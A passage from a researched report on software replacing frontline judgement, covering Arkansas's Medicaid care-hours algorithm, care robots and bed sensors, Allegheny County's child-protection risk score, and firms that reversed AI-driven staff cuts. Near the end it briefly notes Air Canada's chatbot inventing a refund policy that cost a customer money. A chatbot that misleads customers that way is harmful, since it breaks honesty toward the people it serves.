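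Fries had also recommended that states either let existing clients keep their hours or cut the hours gradually, and that they leave people some room to adjust the results. He said Arkansas ignored his advice. Letting people adjust the results would have addressed most of the objections about lost judgement.

### The rulings and the next system

The courts ruled mainly on whether the state had told people what it was doing. In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*, the federal judge, Marshall (2016), ruled that the state had given Jacobs inadequate notice but rejected her claim that it lacked clear standards for setting hours. In the state case, Kemp upheld a temporary order protecting the seven plaintiffs. The evidence included a December 2015 letter in which the state told clients that the programme's name was changing and that they would "continue to receive the same services".

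On 14 May 2018 the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the state from using the algorithm for anyone until it had adopted the rule with proper notice. The department obtained an emergency rule from legislators the same week. Griffen suspended it and found the department in contempt, but the state's supreme court later overturned the contempt order, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. By mid-June, 870 applications and 1,360 annual assessments were waiting because the department believed it had no lawful way to process them.

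A new rule took effect on 1 October 2018. Griffen accepted that the state had adopted it properly and lifted his ban, so Womack (2019), in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, dismissed the state's appeal as moot. None of these rulings settled whether the hours met people's needs.

By then legislators had lost patience with the algorithm, and in 2019 the state moved to another system, the Arkansas Independent Assessment. Pitman (2022) describes how it works in *AR Choices in Homecare Renewal*. A nurse employed by a contractor assesses the person, and the result places them in a tier, which helps to determine a budget. A state nurse then discusses the person's needs and preferences with them and writes a care plan that has to fit the budget. State nurses thus regained a say in how to spend the budget, but they still couldn't change its size.

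The new system started badly. It found 30% of the people on the programme ineligible for any care, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the lawyers who sued the state again. The state settled for almost $500,000 and agreed to fix its appeals process. *ARChoices Update*, an email De Liban (2019) wrote during the first year, reported that more than 85 people had phoned Legal Aid in nine months, most of them because they were about to lose their care. Legal Aid had largely succeeded in getting them reassessed, and they then qualified. So many people failing one assessment and passing the next suggests that the state had not yet achieved the consistency it wanted.

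In 2026 the department was still revising who should judge need, this time in a separate personal care programme with about 17,000 people. In January it proposed to let doctors decide. A state senator, Missy Irvin, objected that patients would leave a doctor who refused them, and the department withdrew the plan, according to KUAF's *Lawmakers question Medicaid in-home care eligibility proposal* (2026). The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Notice of Rule Making*, published in June, proposed that the contractor first look for a relevant diagnosis in insurance claims. A nurse from the company providing the care would then assess the person face to face. Irvin's objection also applies to this nurse, whose employer earns money from the care she recommends. The state's own nurses, who visited people before 2016, had less of a stake in the decision than either the doctors or the company's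 nurses.

### Robots in a Japanese nursing home

For his book *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright studied a publicly funded Japanese nursing home he calls Sakura. Almost all the residents had dementia or a physical disability. In AAGE's interview *Relatives and Robots*, Wright said he wanted to "push back against" the popular story that care robots would solve Japan's problems.

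The home tried three machines. Hug, which resembled a small forklift, lifted residents out of beds and chairs. Paro, a robotic baby seal that responded to sound and touch, kept them company. Pepper, a humanoid robot, led exercises and other recreation.

Hug addressed a real problem. A resident who could not stand had to be lifted about eight times a day, and 86% of the staff complained of back pain. But they had to wheel the machine from room to room, which used up time they would otherwise have spent with residents, and they soon stopped using it. Paro was more popular, but staff had to keep an eye on it, because one resident became so attached to the seal that she would not eat or go to bed without it. Pepper could demonstrate an exercise, but residents joined in only when a care worker stood beside it and copied its movements. Someone also had to clean the robots, start them up and put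 them away. The director concluded that none of them had saved enough work, and the home sent them back. (He may have been too hard on Paro, since some of the residents' reactions that Wright describes were warmer than this verdict suggests.)

Wright found that when staff lifted a resident, they also held and joked with them, which was meant to give both worker and resident *anshin*, or peace of mind. A care worker can also learn about a resident's condition during a lift. She may notice that he is putting less weight on one leg than yesterday, that his skin is hot, or that he did not laugh at a joke he usually likes. Much of this would be hard to write in a care plan, and she might act on some of it without knowing why.

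That last step is an inference. Wright wrote mainly about reassurance and the quality of care. He did not count illnesses that staff noticed by touch or missed when a machine did the lifting. The robots were also used too briefly for any such loss to show up.

Other homes have had better results. Stanford APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality* describes research on Japanese nursing homes that reached the conclusion in the article's title. These findings do not necessarily contradict those of Wright, who observed three robots in one home. Robots that save time can give staff more time for residents, but the robots at Sakura took up staff time.

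### Bed sensors in Canadian care homes

Sensors reduce contact between staff and residents less noticeably than robots do. In *Enhancing Quality of Resident Care and Staff Efficiency Through Implementation of Sensors*, Freeman, Otalvaro Zapata and Sargent (2025) studied three care homes in western Canada that had put sensors under residents' beds. The sensors track movement, heart rate and breathing, and alert staff when someone gets up. Night staff can look at a screen instead of opening every door.

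The old checks had drawbacks. One nurse described going round every hour to listen for breathing, and sometimes waking residents by shaking them to make sure they were all right. Another remembered a man who used to fall at night, forget his call bell and slide across the floor to the door to get help. With a sensor, staff know at once when such a resident has left his bed.

Of the staff surveyed, 64% agreed that the sensors helped keep residents safe, and 84% said that they provided information about the night that had not been available before. When the sensors showed that nobody had slept well, staff at one home replaced the chair exercises with a film.

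But only 54% trusted the alerts. Slow Wi-Fi delayed some of them, and cleaners knocked sensors out of place when they moved beds. The readings were also wrong for one resident who weighed very little and for two who shared a bed. The designers had not allowed for these cases, just as the designers in Arkansas had not allowed for an amputee. The staff knew these residents well enough to distrust the readings, but a night worker who had never been into their rooms might have believed them.

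There is little evidence on safety itself. Freeman and colleagues did not measure falls, and 76% of the survey answers came from the home where the sensors had worked best. They also cite a randomised trial in hospitals in which bed alarms made no significant difference to falls. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Enhancing Quality of Care*, a 2026 review, reports that electronic records enhanced with AI were associated with 9% fewer falls causing major injury among long-stay nursing home residents. However, homes that buy such records may be better run in other ways. Software that analyses records also does not necessarily reduce visits to residents' rooms, so the result does not show whether fewer visits are safe.

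### Losing discretion and losing contact

An Arkansas nurse who visited Ledgerwood in 2016 could still see what he needed but no longer had the power to act on it. The state could have used her knowledge again within days by letting her set the hours, as Legal Aid wanted. A researcher could also have asked the nurses which results they thought were wrong and why.

Neither remedy works when staff lose physical contact with residents. A care worker who no longer lifts a resident does not know that his leg has become weaker, so she has nothing to tell a researcher and no reason to override anything. New staff may never learn to feel such a change. This loss of knowledge is also less likely to provoke a complaint than a cut in care hours. Ledgerwood knew he had lost 24 hours of care a week and called a lawyer, but a resident with dementia cannot report that nobody noticed he was getting ill.

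Nurses who lose discretion over care hours may also lose contact with the people they assess. Once a nurse visits only to fill in a form, a cheaper way to get the answers becomes tempting, and the 2026 proposal in Arkansas would let a contractor turn people down on the basis of insurance claims before any nurse had met them. Nurses who never set hours also get less practice at judging how many a person needs, so they might use discretion less well if the state restored it ten years later.

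Contact with patients can also be of little use if nobody respects what staff learn from it. Nurses at one of the Canadian homes already knew that their patients were sleeping badly, but a manager there said that doctors took their reports more seriously once sensor data supported them. She called the data "objective", the word Arkansas had used for its algorithm.

A care home that wants to save staff time would do better to automate night checks before washing. A carer who opens a door at 3 a.m. learns little more than whether the resident is breathing, and may wake them, so a reliable sensor is a reasonable substitute. Staff can notice bruises, sores, weight loss and pain when they help a resident wash, and a bed sensor detects none of these directly.

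## Child-protection staff who overrode a faulty risk score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take reports of possible child neglect work with a computed risk score. They can override it, unlike the nurses in Arkansas, who could not change the hours that the software produced. For the first year and a half, a technical fault sometimes caused the Allegheny staff's screens to show the wrong score. Researchers later used the records to find out whether staff had followed these scores.

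### What the score predicts

A teacher, relative or neighbour rings the county's hotline. A call screener takes the report, looks up the family in the county's databases and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision. State law requires an investigation of some allegations, such as sexual abuse, but the county can decide whether to investigate most reports of neglect, truancy or parental drug use.

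In August 2016 the county gave these staff the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Its developers built it from nearly 77,000 earlier reports and 800 items of administrative data, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). The data included previous reports, criminal records and use of public mental health services.

The first version contained two models. One estimated the chance that a child would go into foster care within two years if the county investigated. The other estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if it did not. Each model gave every child in the report a score from 1 to 20, and staff saw only the highest:

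$$S = \max_i \, \max(P_i, R_i)$$

Here *P* is the foster-care score of child *i* and *R* is the score for another report. If any child's foster-care score reached 18, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in". A supervisor could still decide not to investigate, but had to document the reasons.

### What staff hear on the phone

The first version of the tool took no account of what the caller alleged. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) is based on about 37 hours of observations and interviews with nine call screeners and four supervisors. By then the tool included broad categories of allegation, but staff still had information that it lacked. In one case the score was high, apparently because of a father's record, but the screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another the score was low, but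 the caller had described a worrying visiting relative. Staff also recognised "retaliation reports", in which separated parents repeatedly report each other. Each report adds to the family's history and can raise the score.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) gives further examples from the same visits. One family scored 20, the maximum, but the child was already in custody, so the screener saw no point in investigating. Another report, about a mother of four, scored only 11. The screener recommended an investigation because of an allegation of drug use, the presence of young children, an earlier truancy case and the state of some of the children's teeth. The screener said that one or two of these alone would not have been enough.

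A developer could fairly easily add a field for a parent in jail or a child in custody, but would have more trouble writing down how the screener weighed the four concerns about the mother.

### The fault and the test

The fault made some of the tool's database queries return zero instead of the correct value, so a parent with several previous reports could appear to have none. Most of the resulting scores were right or nearly right, but a few were far off.

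De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that staff should have seen. They left out reports that had no score, that the law required the county to investigate, or that concerned families already under investigation. That left 11,802 reports containing 27,575 records, one for each child in each report. Among cases with similar displayed scores, they compared how often staff investigated those where the score was too low, correct or too high. If staff had simply followed the displayed score, they would have investigated all three groups at the same rate.

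Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, child-protection staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. When a case should have carried the mandatory label, the displayed score made little difference to how likely they were to investigate it, even if the foster-care score was more than 12 points too low.

Staff were less good at spotting scores that were too high, and did so clearly only at the top of the scale. They investigated 66% of all cases with a mandatory label, and 57% of those that had been given the label wrongly. In a follow-up paper, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) used regression analysis and again found that staff corrected most of the errors, though they tended slightly to follow the tool when overriding it needed a supervisor's approval.

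The fault allowed an unusually clear test of frontline judgement. When a worker disagrees with a score, it is usually hard to tell which is right, and the worker's decision affects what happens next. In this case, the fault changed the score staff saw but not the family, the call or the records they could open themselves. Researchers could not ethically have created the same comparison by showing staff false scores about real children.

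Caseworkers' decisions also provided a check on whether staff had chosen the right cases, because the caseworkers who visit families do not see the score. In the 11-to-15 group, they offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose displayed score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that group.

The fault was not random, though, because it could affect only families who already had something on record. More importantly, staff could look up the correct records, and many had learned to interpret them before the tool existed. Some of the information they corrected was therefore already in the county's written records. The result is good evidence for keeping someone who can check the case independently, but weaker evidence that the staff had unwritten knowledge. It also cannot show that staff would outperform a properly working score,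 because their decisions were judged against the corrected score.

### Race and the score

Cheng and colleagues compared the staff's decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. (The county has never let the tool decide alone.) They originally reported that the score alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates for Black and white children, and that staff had reduced it to nine. The county then sent them better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, ran the figures again:

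| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Score alone, 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Score alone, mandatory label only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The cut-off of 15 slightly biases the comparison against the tool, because with the corrected data it would have led to investigations of about 59% of these children, while staff investigated about 47%. But the gap would still have been 11.7 points if the county had investigated only the roughly 27% of children with a mandatory label. The finding that staff narrowed the gap therefore does not seem to depend on the cut-off.

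Some staff said they deliberately allowed for bias in who gets reported, while others said they had not been thinking about race. Most thought the score penalised families for using public services, which Black families in the county used more often. A smaller racial gap in investigation rates is not necessarily better, because a group whose children face more danger may need more investigations. Neither version of the analysis could separate justified differences from unjustified ones.

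### What staff had been told about the tool

Most of the staff Kawakami and colleagues met knew very little about how the tool worked, although many had used it for years. One asked a researcher to explain it. The county published detailed documents about the tool online but deliberately told its own staff little, because the designers feared staff would adjust the entries to get the score they wanted.

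Staff experimented to learn how the score worked. They bet on what it would be, or ran it with and without a particular relative to see what changed. They got much of it right, but some thought that any extra person on a report raised the score, when extra children actually lowered it. One screener said the allegation made no difference, then watched the score rise after adding new allegations.

Staff also felt pressure to agree with the score. An analytics team discussed overrides at monthly meetings. Staff were asked for written reasons on the override form but rarely got a useful reply, and one said that when they did get a reply, "we are told why we're wrong". Some screeners and supervisors admitted that they sometimes followed the score against their own judgement.

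### The case against trusting overrides

The county had reasons to want more consistency. It says that before it adopted the tool, screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and turned away one in four of the highest-risk ones, and different screeners made different decisions. These figures are based on the tool's own estimates of risk, so their accuracy depends partly on the tool's. But one of the screeners who spoke to Kawakami and colleagues also thought decisions had become more consistent.

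The score may have made staff fairer too. The county cites an analysis by Rittenhouse and colleagues, which used reports unaffected by the tool as a comparison and estimated that the tool closed 46% of the racial gap in investigations. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving staff the score reduced the racial disparity in investigations of low-risk children. However, Fogliato and colleagues found no effect on disparities in the tool's first years in Allegheny. Staff probably corrected some of the score's bias, and using the score probably made their own decisions less biased in some places.

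In other fields, overrides have made decisions worse. Fogliato and colleagues cite research on pricing and stock control in which people lowered performance by departing from the software's recommendations, and a bail study in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored middling scores, and explained disagreements by saying that the algorithm relied too much on history and lacked context. That is often true, but a caseworker who had misjudged a family could give the same explanation.

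It is difficult to settle who is right because nobody has measured whether the children were harmed. Foster care placement is a poor measure of harm, since some children enter care because they have fallen out with their parents, while others stay at home in danger. An investigation also makes removal more likely, because the agency that investigates can also remove the child. A second report may mean only that the parents are still fighting. The services that families received after the fault show what the agency decided to provide, not whether a child was injured or neglected.

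The score has some validity, since Cheng and colleagues cite evidence that children with higher scores on the second version had more hospital stays for injuries. But screeners mostly looked for immediate danger, such as a home with no food, rather than what might happen within two years. Cheng and colleagues first found that the score alone was more accurate than staff at predicting the outcomes the tool was built to predict (51.0% to 46.5%). With the corrected data, staff were more accurate (50.4% to 48.4%), and the researchers withdrew any conclusion about which was better.

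### What has happened to the tool

The county introduced a second version in December 2018, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019). This version no longer predicted further reports, because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. It also stopped using welfare records and added the broad categories of allegation, because staff had wanted the allegation to count.

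By 2024 the software also set a default decision for some reports. A score of 18 to 20 with a child under 16 in the home defaulted to an investigation, and a score of 1 to 12 with no child under seven defaulted to no investigation. Supervisors could override either default and regularly did. But a family with the low-risk label would now be investigated only if a supervisor overrode the software.

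The dispute over the tool's fairness continued in 2023, when the American Civil Liberties Union published an analysis of it. According to the database entry *Incident 502*, the analysis found that the tool led to more investigations of Black families and gave higher scores to households with disabled residents. In October 2026, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, still described the tool as supporting the county's call screeners.

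### Overrides as a source of rules and tests

Supervisors overrode between a fifth and a third of the mandatory labels, depending on how researchers counted, and were supposed to write down why each time. The county could have grouped these reasons, such as parents reporting each other or a relative with no contact with the child, and checked what later happened to the children. A recurring reason that the outcomes supported could become a new input or rule, or a test for a new system. For example, a developer could make two copies of the report that scored 20, one with the child at home and one with the child in custody, and see whether the system treats them differently.

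The checking matters because an override records what a worker believed, which may be wrong. The log also doesn't show when a screener disagreed with the score but gave in. One worker avoided entering too many allegations if they might raise the score unfairly, which would leave as little trace as the NHS Direct nurses' steering.

In 2024 the county planned to give screeners feedback on which of their overrides might improve or weaken decisions. That would help screeners learn, but the developers also need to know why screeners overrode the scores.

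There may not be much time left to collect screeners' reasons for overriding the score. Staff told Kawakami and colleagues that they disagreed with the tool less than they used to, partly because they had given up on improving it. Four of the nine screeners had never done the job without it. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the score more closely than those of senior colleagues who had screened calls before the tool arrived. If the county ever let the score decide alone, feuding parents would still report each other, but screeners would no longer override high scores and explain why they were wrong.

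## Companies that cut customer service staff and reversed

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia decided that it no longer needed 45 of its customer service staff. In August it apologised and offered to keep them. The Swedish buy-now-pay-later company Klarna and the carmaker Ford have also turned back to people after relying heavily on AI. Ford more or less says it did so because it had lost knowledge it needed, but the bank and Klarna had other reasons.

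### The bank's forecast

In June 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA) put an AI "voice bot" on its customer enquiries line. The bot identified what callers wanted and passed them to a specialist where necessary, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. The bank said this left staff free for calls that "need empathy and experience". At the end of July it announced that it would cut 45 roles because the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*. The Market Online's *'Not redundant'* (2025) instead describes the 2,000 as a fall that the bank expected, which would be a much weaker reason for cutting jobs than a measured fall.

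Staff told their union that calls were rising. Managers were offering overtime and had put team leaders on the phones, according to the Finance Sector Union's *WIN*. The union said the bank would not be open about its call figures, and took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. By 21 August the bank had reversed its decision. It told Information Age that it "should have been more thorough" and that the roles were not redundant. The 45 workers could keep their jobs, move to another job in the bank or leave with a payment.

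*CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025) reports that the bank conceded workloads had increased, as staff had claimed. This was hardly tacit knowledge, since managers had offered overtime and the bank could presumably count its calls. According to the union, management admitted that it had not properly considered that the increase would last for months. If so, managers had noticed the increase but assumed it was temporary. The staff answering the calls may have better understood why customers were ringing, but no report gives the reasons.

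The bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week was also a poor argument for cutting 45 jobs, as anyone who had spent a week on the phones could have pointed out. It works out to about 44 calls per person per week, or nine a day. Each call would have to take 47 minutes to fill a 35-hour week. This comparison is rough, because at least one of the 45 worked on written messages.

Kelly Services (2026), a staffing firm, later wrote that the voice bot had increased the number of calls. This claim is too strong, because calls could have risen for other reasons after the bot was introduced.

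### The employee who helped to build a chatbot

One of the 45 was Kathryn Sullivan, 63, who had worked at the bank for 25 years. "Inadvertently, I was training a chatbot that took my job," she said. Her claim that she inadvertently trained a chatbot is well supported. In the Finance Sector Union's *CBA’s AI debacle a case study in what not to do*, she describes spending several years on secondment to a team that wrote scripts and procedures for the bank's messaging system. Rose reports in *Bank admits 'mistake' over worker who lost job to AI* that she also tested the replies of the bank's chatbot, Bumblebee, and expected another post when the work was finished.

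The second half is less certain. ITPro treats Bumblebee and the voice bot as the same system, but the voice bot answered telephone calls and Sullivan's chatbot handled written messages. She helped build the chatbot, but the bank cited the voice bot to justify the cuts that included her job. The bank may have had no plans for her once the scripts were done. She had never believed that the chatbot could handle a whole exchange with a customer, and the bank's admission that her role was not redundant is consistent with her view.

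At the annual meeting in October, the bank's chairman told Sullivan, "We made a mistake." She pointed out that some of the 45 workers had been given different jobs from the ones they lost. She decided not to return. The bank presumably still has her scripts, but it can no longer ask her which replies went wrong in testing or why she chose a particular wording. Her treatment also gives colleagues a reason to keep what they know to themselves.

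### How Klarna used more AI and more people

Klarna launched an assistant built on OpenAI's technology in early 2024. A month later, Klarna announced that the assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents, made 25% fewer repeat enquiries and finished their chats in under two minutes instead of 11, according to FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*.

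The assistant seems to have handled mostly easy questions. A typical one was whether a customer's payment had gone through. If so, these comparisons overstate its ability, because equal satisfaction scores do not show equal skill when people are left with the harder conversations. March (2025) reports in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* that Sebastian Siemiatkowski, the chief executive, admitted that Klarna's phone menus and help pages had not been very good. A decent help page might have answered some of the same questions. The writer Gergely Orosz tried the assistant and found that it accurately recited Klarna's documents and quickly passed him to a person.

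In May 2025 Klarna's CEO, Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". He promised that customers could always reach a human. Klarna's recruitment drive had so far produced two freelance agents, according to Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, though many reporters took Siemiatkowski's remarks as a retreat from AI. A week later he told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Klarna CEO*, that AI was taking on more of the work and now did as much as 800 agents. By November the figure was 853, according to the Global Payroll Association's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025).

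The two statements are compatible because they concern different conversations. In May 2025 the assistant handled about 1.3 million enquiries a month, still two-thirds of all chats, which would leave roughly 650,000 for people. Klarna could spend more on those while the assistant took over the simpler ones among them. For instance, the assistant could now explain why Klarna had turned a customer down for a service, which it couldn't do at first. The "equivalent of 800 agents" is a measure of workload, so it doesn't show how well Klarna treats a customer with a complicated dispute.

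It isn't clear that the assistant caused the "lower quality". Siemiatkowski said that the outsourced agents had "limited product knowledge and followed rigid templates", so he may have been unhappy with the human service too. He also said that nobody lost a job, because the agents worked for contractors rather than Klarna and moved on to other clients. Klarna did not try to get them back and instead recruited some of its own customers to work flexible hours. He told a podcast in early 2026 that satisfaction with these recruits was "through the roof", according to Customer Experience Dive.

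Enthusiastic customers may well know the product better than the contractors did, but they are less likely to have spent years hearing from people who can't pay. Siemiatkowski had a low opinion of the old agents, but they may still have learned something useful, since the doctors in the surgery study also underestimated what their receptionists knew.

"Reversal" overstates Klarna's change. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 Siemiatkowski expected the company's workforce to shrink from 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs. That November, a spokesperson told Hong (2026), in *‘AI rebounding’*, that Klarna had begun hiring a "small number" of skilled people directly and needed human agents "for complex, sensitive cases".

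### Ford's experienced engineers

Ford's engineers are not frontline workers, but the company describes its missing knowledge more clearly than either the bank or Klarna. In June 2026 it said it had hired 350 veteran engineers, known internally as "gray beards", over the previous three years. Some were former employees and others came from suppliers. They train junior staff, run weekly design reviews and have reprogrammed AI tools that were not working well, according to *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026).

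Charles Poon, who runs vehicle hardware engineering at Ford, said the company had mistakenly expected that introducing AI and "ingesting the design requirements that we had" would produce a high-quality product. The tools also needed training by the most experienced people, he said in SupplyChainBrain's *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers*. In a hypothetical example not from Ford, a requirement might state the load a bracket must bear without mentioning that an earlier bracket met the same requirement and cracked. Outlook Business' *Ford Calls Back Its 'Gray Beards' After Betting Too Much on AI* reports that Poon also said Ford had not preserved experienced engineers' knowledge before many of them left.

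Ford admits here that it built its tools from documents and that the documents were not enough. But its account does not suggest that AI had pushed these engineers out. Bussewitz (2026), in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants*, writes that Ford had "hired or promoted" the 350, so not all of them were new to the company.

Ford's quality has improved by one measure. It rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in the 2026 JD Power survey, which covers the first three months of ownership. It was still the most recalled carmaker in America, though its managers say recalls reflect older work and will fall. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the veterans, because Ford was changing its whole approach to quality at the time. Ford also kept its AI, including a system that uses more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants to check things like hose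 connections.

### Surveys of rehiring

Several firms have tried to count reversals. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) gives the details of the SHL survey below, and HRD's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?* gives those of the Canadian survey. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) reports the Gartner survey and the size of Robert Half's American sample.

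| Sponsor and its business | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| SHL, staff assessment | 2,036 workers in the US and Britain, June–July 2026 | AI had replaced them and the same employer had asked them back: 19% in the US, 13% in Britain |
| Robert Half, recruitment | About 2,000 American hiring managers, 2026 | Cut roles because of AI, then restored the same or similar ones: 29%, and 32% in a July survey |
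| Robert Half, recruitment | 1,365 Canadian hiring managers, 2026 | Of employers that cut jobs in early AI adoption, 34% had restored them |
| Gartner, business research and advice | 321 customer service leaders, October 2025 | Had cut staff as they adopted AI: 20% |

SHL's 19% figure for the United States is too high to take literally. The country has roughly 160 million workers, so 19% would be about 30 million people. Employers blamed AI for only about 176,000 announced job cuts in 2025 and the first ten months of 2026, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas that Hong cites. Employers do not always announce cuts or give AI as the reason, but those omissions could hardly account for tens of millions of jobs. Many respondents must have understood "replaced" loosely, perhaps as losing some of their tasks. The survey also counted people who were invited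 to return, whether or not they accepted.

Sources disagree about which managers Robert Half's American figure of 32% is a share of. Hong reports it as a share of managers whose organisations had cut jobs because of AI. Kelly Services reports it as a share of all hiring managers, which is closer to the wording of Robert Half's *The AI hiring paradox*. Hong's version is easier to believe. If Gartner is right that only a fifth of service leaders had cut staff, a third of all employers can hardly have cut jobs and then restored them.

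Of the managers who had restored roles, 40% said the work needed institutional knowledge or context that AI couldn't replace, but 39% cited higher business demand. "Institutional knowledge" could mean recognising a caller who is being defrauded, or just knowing who approves invoices.

Robert Half earns money when companies hire, and SHL sells the kind of assessment it says companies should have done before cutting staff. Both had an interest in asking about regret, though they may have reported their results honestly. Personnel records are a useful check on those results. According to the blog Can Robots Take My Job, the analytics firm Visier examined data on 2.4 million workers at 142 companies and found that companies rehired 5.3% of the people they had laid off. That figure covers layoffs for any reason, so it doesn't measure how often companies reversed AI-related cuts either.

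Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2027 half of the companies that attributed job cuts to AI will rehire people for similar work under different titles. It also says that most recent cuts were caused more by economic conditions than by automation alone. A company that blamed AI for cuts it made to save money might rehire when business improves, without having learned anything about AI.

### What a reversal proves

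The Commonwealth Bank made a poor forecast and then faced a union at a tribunal, with another hearing due on 25 August. It might have recognised the mistake without that pressure, but probably not within a month. Klarna's claims about replacing agents had angered people, and the company was months away from listing its shares in New York. Promising a human to anyone who wanted one was therefore good publicity, whether or not the assistant had performed badly.

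News coverage is a poor guide to how often such cuts fail. Companies seldom announce that their cuts went smoothly, although Klarna did so prominently. Some companies whose cuts failed also keep quiet, and SHL's Lucy Beaumont told Bussewitz that companies may rehire discreetly because shareholders liked the original cuts. Employers blamed AI for more than twice as many announced cuts in the first ten months of 2026 as in all of 2025.

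None of the three cases shows that a customer came to harm because a company had lost frontline knowledge. The bank's callers may have waited longer, but the published accounts give no waiting times. Siemiatkowski did not say how "lower quality" had affected particular customers. Ford's customers did receive faulty cars, and recalls were costing the company $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024, but Ford has not traced a particular defect to the loss of an engineer's knowledge. Ivanova mentions a clearer case of harm at Air Canada, whose chatbot invented a refund policy and cost a customer $880 until the airline had to pay it back. The chatbot's answer, like Tessa's diet advice, contradicted a policy the organisation already had.

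Managers reverse job cuts when they can see a problem, such as a long queue or a warranty bill. Suppose a bank replaces experienced staff with a bot that doesn't notice, as they did, when an elderly caller is repeating instructions from someone else in the room. The bank would record a short call and a completed transfer. If the customer later reported fraud, the bank might never connect it with the job cuts.

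### Buying knowledge back

In SHL's survey, only 8% of the workers who said AI had replaced them would refuse outright to return, though 51% of those asked back wanted a substantial pay rise. The bank reversed its cuts before most of its 45 staff had gone, so it mainly avoided losing knowledge. Ford is a better test of whether lost knowledge can be recovered. Its experience suggests that a company can buy back much of what individuals know, even from people who learned it at a supplier.

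Ford had an advantage, though, because much of what an engineer learned about brackets ten years ago is still true, whereas the emoji codes a TikTok moderator knew would be out of date after a year away. Ford also knew what was going wrong and which kind of specialist it needed, but a bank that had never learned what its phone staff noticed would not know whom to rehire.

The surveys of managers count restored roles, not returning people, so they cannot show how often companies recover knowledge. Forrester, a research firm, predicted in late 2025 that companies would quietly reverse about half of the layoffs they attributed to AI, and that most would hire cheaper workers abroad. Robert Half's survey would count those hires as a reversal, but the new staff would have to learn the work from the same documents as the software.

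## Support agents whose chats trained an AI assistant

A company that wants software to learn more than its manuals contain can also use records of skilled staff doing the work, and it may hold millions of them. In 2020 a large American business-software company began to use an assistant trained on past chats between support staff and customers. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 of the company's human support agents and found that the assistant helped the weaker ones work more like the best. This is the strongest evidence from any study that software can pick up tacit skill from records. But people still answered every customer, and the study measured speed and satisfaction, not safety.

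### How the assistant learned

The customers were small American businesses with questions about matters like payroll and taxes. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines. Chats averaged about 40 minutes, and agents spent most of that time finding out what was wrong. The best agents tended to ask more questions before offering a solution, which saved them from solving the wrong problem.

Nobody had to turn that habit into a rule, because the assistant learned from past chats. Its supplier started with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and trained it further on a large set of chats labeled with their results, such as whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took. The supplier gave extra weight to chats by top performers, then trained the model to prioritize replies that showed empathy and pointed to the right technical documents.

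Suppose a customer writes "I can't log in". Some agents send instructions for resetting the password, while others first ask whether caps lock is on. If chats where the agent asks about caps lock more often end in a quick solution, training makes the model more likely to suggest that question. The model learns from what agents typed, whether or not they could have explained it, so Polanyi's point that skilled people cannot report the cues they rely on matters less here.

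The assistant monitored each live chat and suggested replies and links to internal documents to the agent. The customer didn't see the suggestions, and the agent could use, edit or ignore them. If the assistant had too little training data on a topic, it made no suggestion.

### How the staggered introduction reveals the effect

The company could not give everyone the assistant at once because each agent had to attend a three-hour introduction and only two people were available to teach it. Managers sent members of the same team to different sessions to avoid disrupting the service. As a result, agents who did the same job in the same office got the assistant months apart. On average, 5% of a team had it in October 2020 and 70% had it in January 2021.

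Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare how an agent's work changed on getting the assistant with how it changed over the same months among agents who did not yet have it. Their equation was:

$$y_{it} = \delta_t + \alpha_i + \beta\,AI_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

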